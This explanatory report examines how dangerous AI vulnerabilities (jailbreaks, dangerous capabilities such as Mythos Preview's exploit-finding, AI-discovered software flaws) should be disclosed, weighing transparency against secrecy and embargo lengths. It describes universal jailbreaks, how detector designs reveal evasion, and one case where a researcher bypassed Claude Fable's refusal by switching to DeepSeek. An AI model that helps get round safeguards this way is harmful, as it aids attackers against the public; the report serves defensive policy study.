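# Reporting dangerous AI vulnerabilities when transparency duties and security secrecy conflict

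## What is a dangerous AI vulnerability, and why do openness and secrecy conflict over it?

A dangerous AI vulnerability is a weakness or capability of an artificial intelligence system that someone could use to cause serious harm. Outside researchers, AI companies' own staff, government testers and, increasingly, AI models find many of these vulnerabilities. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. The company that built the system needs to know so it can act. Customers, regulators and the public also have a claim to know, because they bear the risk. But the details that help a customer take precautions can also help a criminal attack, and some AI weaknesses have no fix that would make publication safe.

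Computer security has had a version of this problem since the 1980s. The usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, think paying people to report ways around AI safeguards could help in much the same way. How well coordinated disclosure works for AI depends on what the finder has discovered.

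### Four kinds of finding

The terminology is still imprecise. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, uses "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a system's safety or security policy. That definition suits a form meant to accept everything, but it is too broad for deciding who should be told what, because people report at least four different things.

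The most familiar kind is a software vulnerability, a flaw in code that lets someone do something the system's owner did not permit. AI products are software, so they have these flaws too. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which are anything that stops it from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a classifier that screens requests and answers. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can give serious help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI models now also find vulnerabilities in other people's software, which may have nothing to do with AI.

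| What someone finds | Who can fix it | Can they fix it fully? | Whom a leak would endanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw in an AI product | The company that runs the product | Usually, by changing the code | The product's users |
| Jailbreak | The developer of each model it works on | A single jailbreak, usually; jailbreaks in general, not so far | Mostly outsiders, such as victims of an attack the model helped to plan |
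| Dangerous capability | Nobody can patch it; the developer can withhold the model or add safeguards | No | Anyone a user of the model might attack |
| Flaw in other software, found by an AI model | The people who maintain that software | Yes, once users install the fix | Everyone running the unfixed version |

An ordinary security flaw can be fixed quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user, and the test attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Keeping a flaw secret for that long does the public very little harm.

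Jailbreaks persist even though safeguards have improved. AISI found a way past some safeguard in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Companies and researchers disagree about what a fix would mean. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) collected the reasons AI vendors give for rejecting such reports. Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excluded some model problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it hears of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

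Both can be right, because a developer can fix one jailbreak while others still work. Research by one of those two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

Google also told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a fair description of Google's systems, since a jailbreak doesn't open anyone else's account, but it leaves out the people the user may go on to harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to design explosives and plan attacks. Governments have also begun to treat jailbreaks as a security matter. An alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its launch.

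A flaw in one general-purpose system, such as a jailbreak, often exists in similar systems too, as Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A warning may therefore need to reach rival developers, the services that host models and the companies that build applications on them. Longpre and colleagues found that whoever discovers a flaw currently has to contact each one separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. A developer that has released an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies to repair them.

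A dangerous capability is harder still to fit into the software pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's previous flagship had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not trained the model for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning that also made the model better at repairing software, so there was no defect to remove.

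A developer can control who uses such a model and warn the people it could hurt. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. By October, Anthropic was offering its strongest models to vetted security professionals in three tiers. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), would send evidence of such capabilities to a clearinghouse, a body that checks reports and passes them to everyone affected. In this case the recipients would be defenders, who could prepare for the capability but not fix it.

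Mythos Preview produced many findings of the fourth kind. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic was the finder, but only OpenBSD's maintainers could issue the repair, which they did. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), however, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them by 22 May 2026. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

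### How coordinated disclosure works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking two questions: what should I do with this knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

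The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. Some reports are too vague to act on and others describe known problems, so the vendor tries to reproduce the flaw and decides how urgent it is. The vendor then develops a remedy, usually a patch (a change to the code), though it may be a workaround such as switching off a feature. The finder often checks that the remedy works. Next, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that identifies the flaw and tells users what to do about it. Users who run the software themselves remain exposed until they install the patch, so some finders withhold the full technical details for some weeks after its release.

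An embargo is the period during which those who know of a flaw keep it from everyone else. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can manage the embargo when a vendor does not respond, when the reporter and vendor disagree, or when many vendors share the flaw. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, as well as critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to alert companies that use the vendor's code in their own products, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes anyway. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so a jailbreak that works on many companies' models is harder to keep secret.

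Governments have several of these roles. They act as finders when they test AI models, they run vulnerable systems like any other user, and they regulate vendors. Some also buy undisclosed flaws for their own use, which gives them a reason for secrecy other than allowing time for a patch.

This arrangement came out of a long dispute. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program, or worm, that infected several thousand computers. As Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts, specialists then traded news of flaws on a closed mailing list called Zardoz, where cautious members only hinted at what they knew and others complained that the hints were useless. The rival practice, full disclosure, meant publishing all the details of a flaw as soon as possible. Its critics gained support in 2001, when the Code Red worm infected 359,104 machines in under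 14 hours. Culp (2001), writing from Microsoft's security response centre in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, accused the security community of giving attackers "blueprints". Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, replied that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict the flow of information. He later explained that this was worrying because a company that can suppress news of its flaws has no incentive to fix them.

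Deadlines gave each side part of what it wanted. In 2000, a researcher known as "rain forest puppy" circulated a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply to a report, though not to fix the flaw. That October, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. CERT/CC argued that researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication often go public on their own to force the vendor to act. Microsoft adopted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in 2010, partly to avoid the loaded word "responsible", and most vendors now accept a 90-day limit, according to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*.

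### What the two sides need

Someone who knows that a product has an unfixed flaw can stop using it or limit what it can access. A buyer can choose a competitor, and a regulator can ask why the product is still on sale. If only the developer knows about the flaw, nobody else can take these steps, and the developer is left to judge its own conduct. But attackers can also learn where to look from a public notice, so there are sound reasons both to publish the information and to withhold it.

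In ordinary software, the conflict between openness and secrecy ends once users have installed the patch, because the details are then of little use to an attacker and the vendor can publish them. The same is true of a jailbreak that a developer can close. There is no such end point for a dangerous capability, or for a jailbreak of a model whose files are already on thousands of private machines. In those cases, secrecy that began as a short delay can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

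Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator adopted in August 2026, is based on this difference. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. One of its criteria for a security vulnerability is that a specific and feasible technical fix exists. It decides case by case how to handle behavioural flaws such as manipulation or sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user). Publicising those flaws may help people choose a safer product while giving attackers little, so openness and secrecy may not conflict. Transluce reserves the right never to publish information that would mainly help attackers, such as details enabling the production of biological or chemical weapons, especially where nobody can patch the model.

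The restricted release of Mythos Preview showed how secrecy can weaken accountability. Carlini and colleagues withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found, because nobody had patched them yet, and admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and David Lie called the restricted release responsible but objected that the public had seen "a highlight reel" with no rate of false alarms to judge it by, and that one private company was choosing whose systems to defend first.

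### Existence, severity, remedy and method

Much of the conflict between openness and secrecy is easier to understand if we separate four kinds of information about a vulnerability: that it exists, how much harm it could do, what people can do about it, and how to exploit it. Attackers most want to know how to exploit it, which most people with a legitimate claim to information about the flaw don't need to know.

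In a 2001 passage preserved in the University of Fribourg's history of the debate, Culp objected to publishing "explicit, step-by-step instructions", not to all news of flaws. CERT/CC's deadline applied to disclosing that a flaw existed and how to fix it. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still refuse to publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. Schneier and Lie mostly wanted evidence of severity and reliability. They asked for aggregate figures, and Anthropic could supply some without exposing anyone. In April it said that human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May it reported on 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that people, nearly all at outside security firms, had then checked. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high rating. The measures differ, but the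 later and larger sample looks less flattering to the model, which is a decent reason to ask for such figures.

A company can even put a document about a flaw on record before revealing its contents. For some of the unpatched flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text from the string. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company held that exact text in April. Until then, the hash shows only that some document exists, and readers have to take the severity of the flaw on trust.

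A patch can reveal the method of attack, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work it out. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview proved able to build attacks from flaws that were public but not yet widely patched. With a dangerous capability, there may be hardly any method to hide. The instruction used to make Mythos Preview look for flaws essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in a program. Anyone with access to the model could have thought of that, so Anthropic restricted access.

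## When does publishing a flaw help defenders more than attackers?

### What each side learns

Computer-security specialists often say there is "no security through obscurity". Military planners tend to think that secrecy does improve security, as in the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain how both groups could be right about their own work. His answer, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, starts from how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

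Disclosure improves security when it helps defenders a lot and attackers little. Advocates of open-source software expect this when they publish their code for inspection. An army that published a map of its minefields would help attackers far more than defenders. If the information would help both sides a great deal, defenders do best to share it only among themselves, as the FBI and the CIA might. An embargo on a software flaw is a temporary form of this private sharing. If the information would help neither side much, there is little point in guarding it.

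How much attackers learn depends partly on how often they can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will avoid it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works much better against a single attack than against thousands. Hackers can attack a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly with almost no effort, see what works and share it. Defenders can regain some of the advantage by varying their defences. Swire suggested shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might not work on another.

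By this reasoning, secrecy alone should not protect a chatbot's safeguards for long. An attacker can send thousands of prompts and see from each reply whether the safeguards held. But a company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user overnight and close the accounts of people who keep probing. Some safeguards are also harder to detect than others. Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. A refusal is visible, like the pit, but a monitor that silently flags an account for review is more like the camera, so a company has a better case for keeping the monitor's details secret.

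All this requires estimating what attackers would learn, which is hard. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions, because they assume attackers will need weeks to work something out. It is also hard to know how well the underground trade in flaws works, and so how much attackers already have. Swire agreed that such estimates are often difficult. The model ranks its factors only as high or low, but Swire added in a 2005 mailing-list post that any actual decision depends on their measured size.

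### Do deadlines work, and is finding flaws worth the effort?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to study how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should give a vendor before a flaw becomes public. Patching quickly costs the vendor more than patching slowly, while users suffer much of the damage from attacks, so a vendor left to set its own schedule takes too long. The longer it takes, the more likely an attacker is to find the same flaw. But publishing at once would leave users without a patch.

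The best policy in the model is a deadline earlier than the vendor would choose. The vendor knows the date and works faster to patch the flaw before it is published. If the vendor succeeds, the coordinator never has to reveal an unpatched flaw. An earlier deadline is still best even if some users fail to install the patch.

There is some evidence that immediate publication makes vendors patch faster and makes them more likely to patch at all. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, reports that an empirical study by Arora and colleagues found both this effect and an increase in attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* likewise found that attacks spread faster, reached more targets and were more likely to start after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

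Ozment thought Arora, Telang and Xu had failed to weigh the harm of early publication against the risk of rediscovery (someone else finding the same flaw independently). He also describes a rival model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, in which the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to patch, how dangerous it is and what kind of users it affects. They found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will release a patch. This is a problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

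Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, raised a more basic doubt. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a patch and an advisory, attackers learn of the flaw from them, and many users are slow to install the patch. If the researcher stays silent, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, and then the same public phase as before. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if:

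chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 80% for disclosure to reduce the total damage. Rescorla assumed that every rediscovery would be by an attacker, which favours disclosure, and still found little evidence that disclosure helped. From the records of known flaws, Rescorla could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate throughout a program's life, which would suggest a supply so large that two people would rarely find the same one. Even on the reading most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws remained after about two and a half years. Rescorla acknowledged that the data were poor and limited the argument to routine flaws of known types.

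Ozment replied by looking for rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14 had two or three independent finders. This is good evidence that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but it doesn't settle the argument. If the chance of rediscovery is one in 13, secret attacks would have to do more than twelve times as much harm as public ones for reporting to be worthwhile. The chance over a flaw's whole life must be higher, since Ozment could count only the repeat reports that reached Microsoft before the patch came out. Cheaper searching raises it further, and AI models have made searching much cheaper. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for new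 flaws cheaply.

Rescorla's objection also depends on slow patching. When a company repairs a chatbot on its own servers, users have nothing to install. The company can finish the repair before it publishes anything, so attacks that follow publication do almost no harm to that service. Reporting the flaw is then worthwhile even if others are unlikely to rediscover it. Rescorla allowed for something like this in a footnote, noting that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix flaws without disclosing them. The objection still applies to software that people run themselves, including open-weight models.

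### Why AI research may favour attackers

These arguments assume that somebody can write a patch. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume this. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, pointing out that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month.

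Shevlane and Dafoe argued that each field has to work out for itself whether publication helps, and they listed the factors that decide it. One is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. They excluded the argument, often made by researchers, that another group will soon publish the same result. Instead, they told researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

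Another factor is whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice and understand it, and it may give them everything they need or only one ingredient of many. Knowledge meant for defence can also help them. For example, the design of a detector can show how to evade it. The people who gain most are those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Ready-made attack code extends this group to people with very little skill.

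How much defenders benefit depends on whether they already knew of the danger and whether they can act on the information. A warning about an obvious misuse adds nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution is possible, and how hard it is to spread. The owner of a website can repair it in one place, but when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace locks in buildings all over the world. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, and knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The greater the potential harm, the more it matters whether disclosure favours attackers or defenders.

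These factors favour publishing flaws in ordinary software. Patches often take only weeks, close the flaw completely and reach many users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to stop because it often exploits social habits. In their example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no patch can change and few people would want to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

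The examples in the 2020 argument were mostly fake text and fake voices, which people outside the AI company have to defend against. Today a company that hosts a model can often block a misuse at the source, which makes some AI flaws more like software flaws than that argument suggests.

### A data leak, a jailbreak and a biological capability

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research papers, but the same questions apply to findings that people now report to AI companies. Someone might report a chatbot that shows some users' conversations to strangers, a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models, or a test result showing that a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.

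| | Data leak in a chatbot | Universal jailbreak | Biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Possibly, by probing the service | Skilled ones probably would | They may suspect it, but few can judge the model's answers |
| Could they use it? | Not once the company has fixed it | Yes, if they can copy the prompt | Only with materials and laboratory skill |
| Is there a solution? | Yes | For this jailbreak, usually; for all jailbreaks, no | No patch, though the developer can restrict the model |
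| Does the solution reach everyone? | At once | Only where a developer hosts the model and acts | Not if people have already downloaded the model |
| What can defenders do once they know? | Victims can protect themselves | Other developers can test their own models | Governments and laboratories can prepare, slowly |

The company should fix the data leak and then publish. Attackers gain almost nothing from a flaw that no longer exists, but the people whose conversations leaked benefit a good deal from knowing, because repairing the server does not retrieve their data and they may need to change a password or watch a bank account. In a 2006 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire proposed that companies write to individuals after serious breaches, especially when those people should take concrete steps, and report lesser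 breaches to a regulator. The case for prompt publication depends on the fix being complete. If rival chatbots use the same faulty component, the company should tell its own users at once but withhold the technical details until the other companies have repaired theirs.

The main uncertainty about the jailbreak is how much a fix would block. If each developer can block the whole class of attack from one example, the jailbreak resembles a software flaw that affects many vendors, and the finder can tell them all privately and publish after a deadline. If a fix blocks only that one prompt, publication is harder to judge. Where hundreds of other universal jailbreaks exist, keeping one secret may do little to stop a skilled attacker, who can find another. But a published prompt would still help people who can copy text and could not have found a jailbreak themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe make the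 same point about propaganda, arguing that the ability of a few governments to do the research themselves is no reason to ignore everyone who couldn't.

A deadline also works less well for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. If a vendor misses the deadline, publishing the flaw at least lets customers switch the product off, but the likely victims of a jailbreak can't switch off somebody else's chatbot. Publishing the working prompt to punish a slow developer would mostly harm those victims. The finder could still pressure the developer by publicly naming it and saying it had not fixed the problem.

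For the biological capability, the answer depends on what attackers already believe and whether they can get the model. A bare statement that a leading model can help them adds little if they already assume so, but it may give them the idea if they don't. The risk is small while the developer keeps the model to itself, because attackers can't use it. The risk is much greater when anyone can download the model, because the announcement then identifies a useful tool that nobody can recall. Publishing test details, such as a list of the tasks on which the model helped most, would save attackers time whether or not they can get the model.

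Publishing a flaw helps defenders less when they have few ways to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that decades of work have not produced vaccines for some viruses, such as HIV, so a warning may not lead to protection. Where no patch is possible, a disclosure deadline can't speed one up, but it could still push a developer to restrict a model that it controls.

### When there is no fix

Even without a patch, people who know about a danger can reduce it. A legislature can restrict access to a model, a government department can refuse to buy it, and voters can demand that either of them act. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors include the number of people working on a solution, and people can't work on a problem they haven't heard of. Those who do know may not volunteer the information. In the 2001 draft, Swire distinguished openness that improves a system's security from openness that makes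 its owner accountable, and expected companies with market power and government agencies to keep more secret than is good for society. But Swire wrote in 2005 that large purchasers and market forces often lead to disclosure about proprietary software.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left benefits of this kind out of their framework. They say the framework measures only the effect on security and should be one input to a decision. A disclosure that makes misuse somewhat more likely could therefore still be right.

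The case against disclosure is that harm can come quickly while remedies take years or never arrive. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article on counterterrorism, notes that people often defend revealing a weakness as a way to spur action that would not otherwise happen, while critics reply that doing so recklessly endangers the public. Swire's draft gives some support to secrecy when defenders have patched every hole they can and a flaw remains, because openness then tells more attackers about the flaw without suggesting any improvement. Rescorla adds that even if attackers are bound to find a flaw eventually, it is generally better that they find it later. Publication is also irreversible, while someone who stays silent can still publish later.

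Legislators and buyers rarely need to know how to carry out an attack, so there is a good case for publishing general findings about a flaw's severity, even when no fix exists, but a poor case for publishing working instructions.

Comparisons between models are harder to judge. A careful buyer could use a ranking of models by how much they help with biological weapons to decide which ones to avoid, but an attacker could use it to choose which one to try. The attacker gains little if every model on the list has strong safeguards, but the ranking could do serious harm if the worst one is free to download. The testers could give the ranking privately to regulators and large customers, but then the public would have no way to tell whether the regulators had acted on it.

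## How long should an embargo last now that AI can find the same flaw?

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, so its safe length depends on how soon someone else will find it. Little research existed on that question when 90 days became the usual limit. Ozment's count of repeat reports to Microsoft was one of the few studies until 2017, when two larger ones had very different results.

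### What the older studies measured

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws with no public patch. The collection covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a research group that RAND calls BUSBY. More than half the flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

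The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. That average fits poorly with the yearly figure of 6%, because at a constant rate it would mean that roughly 13% of the flaws became public each year. At either rate, a 90-day embargo looks fairly safe.

However, the flaws that a private group hoards may be unusual. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report what they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes their data as small and potentially idiosyncratic. Their study also measured how often flaws became public, so it would not count an attacker who found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet about it.

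In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 records of flaws reported to vendors, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted how many of these flaws a second party had independently reported. Few people report a flaw that already has a patch, so the count mostly reflects the embargo period.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
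| Chrome (browser), 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser), 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system), 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library), 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated, and the correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The OpenSSL rate is probably too low, because the project kept poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014 after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records.

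Second reports tended to come early. Within a month of the first report, someone else had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws. For both products, these early reports made up more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues saw within a year. The method explains part of this pattern, since nobody can report a flaw again in month four if the vendor patched it in three weeks. Herr and colleagues thought their rates were probably underestimates, partly because criminals who find a flaw have no reason to report it.

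An embargoed flaw is more like those in this second study, because the finder has reported it and other people are often searching the same program. Herr and colleagues also counted cases in which two parties found a flaw with the same tool. They reasoned that attackers are more likely to have a tool if anyone can get it. In 2017 they had in mind fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, but the same reasoning applies to an AI model that anyone can rent.

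### What changed in 2026

In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. Another security company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. One case isn't enough to estimate how often separate teams find the same flaw, but such overlap is expected when they use the same model on the same code.

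AI has also reduced how much information an attacker needs. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) recounts an example from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Developers had shared a security patch for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release a week or two later. Within about ten minutes, someone was probing a website for the flaw. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code.

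Madhavapeddy then experimented with AI agents and reports finding the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Madhavapeddy says this would have been possible well before the public patch. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

This weakens the distinction between announcing that a flaw exists and explaining how to exploit it. When the code is public and the flaw is of a common type, an agent may be able to work out the rest from a sentence naming the affected component. To warn people safely, a finder has to be vaguer than before, which makes the warning less useful to defenders. Attackers may also need less time to prepare than before. In the RAND data, researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so an attacker who rediscovered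 a flaw halfway through an embargo might not have been ready before the patch arrived.

### The new deadlines

Some companies and teams that search for flaws have responded by shortening their deadlines. The largest cut came in November, in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws its models find in other people's software, Anthropic will reduce the period before publication from 90 days to 30 if the severity is high or critical, and to 45 for everything else. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic said older policies were written on the assumption that fixes were developed at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It reported that the rate of rediscovery is rising but gave no figures.

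There are many exceptions, most of them in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline drops to seven days, with a possible seven more. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for flaws that take longer to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure or that require changing a technical standard. If the same weakness affects many projects, Anthropic aims to warn all of them before publishing. It will usually accept the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, which can determine whether the period is 30 or 45 days.

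If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. It previously waited 30 days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for another 30 days, down from 45, so that users have time to install the patch.

The old deadline had not been strict in practice. In the same announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave those maintainers another 30 days. This may have been kind to the people running the software, but vendors will hurry to meet a deadline only if they expect the finder to keep to it.

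Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unpatched flaws in widely used products, is shortening its disclosure deadline more gradually. The deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. The company reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond, or the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. This is more flexible than Anthropic's policy, but vendors can't tell from it when OpenAI might publish without their consent.

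### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what a shorter deadline can achieve. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that attackers rediscover a flaw at a constant rate *r* per day and tell nobody. The chance that one of them finds it within an embargo of *D* days is

1 − e^(−rD)

The expected number of days on which an attacker secretly knows about the flaw is

D − (1 − e^(−rD))/r

The term after the minus sign is the average number of embargo days before any attacker finds the flaw. The result is the time an attacker has to exploit the flaw while nobody else is guarding against it.

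| Assumed rate | Embargo | Chance of rediscovery | Expected days of secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 90 days | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| 10% every 30 days | 90 days | 27% | 12.8 |
| 10% every 30 days | 30 days | 10% | 1.5 |

The lower rate is close to RAND's yearly figure. The higher rate lies between the first-month rates that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome and Android, years before AI models could do this work. Those rates count only rediscoveries reported to the vendor, so the rate among attackers could have been higher or lower. At the higher rate, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 removes almost nine-tenths of the secret days, because attackers are less likely to find the flaw before the embargo ends and have less time to use it if they do.

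But the table assumes that a fix is ready when the embargo ends. Suppose the fix arrives on day 60 whatever the finder does. At the higher rate, if the finder keeps quiet until then, someone else secretly knows about the flaw for about 5.9 days on average. Publishing on day 30 reduces that to 1.5 days, which avoids 4.4 days of possible secret attacks, but it also lets every attacker learn about the flaw 30 days before any user has a patch.

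In this model, publishing before the fix can reduce total harm in two ways. The first is by making the fix arrive sooner. If a day of public exposure is as harmful as a day when one attacker secretly knows about the flaw, the 30-day deadline does better only if it brings the fix forward to about day 34 or earlier. This means that if the threat of publication either gets the fix done by day 30 or has no effect, it has to work about 85% of the time. It has to work more often if public days are more harmful, as they probably are when many attackers can exploit the flaw.

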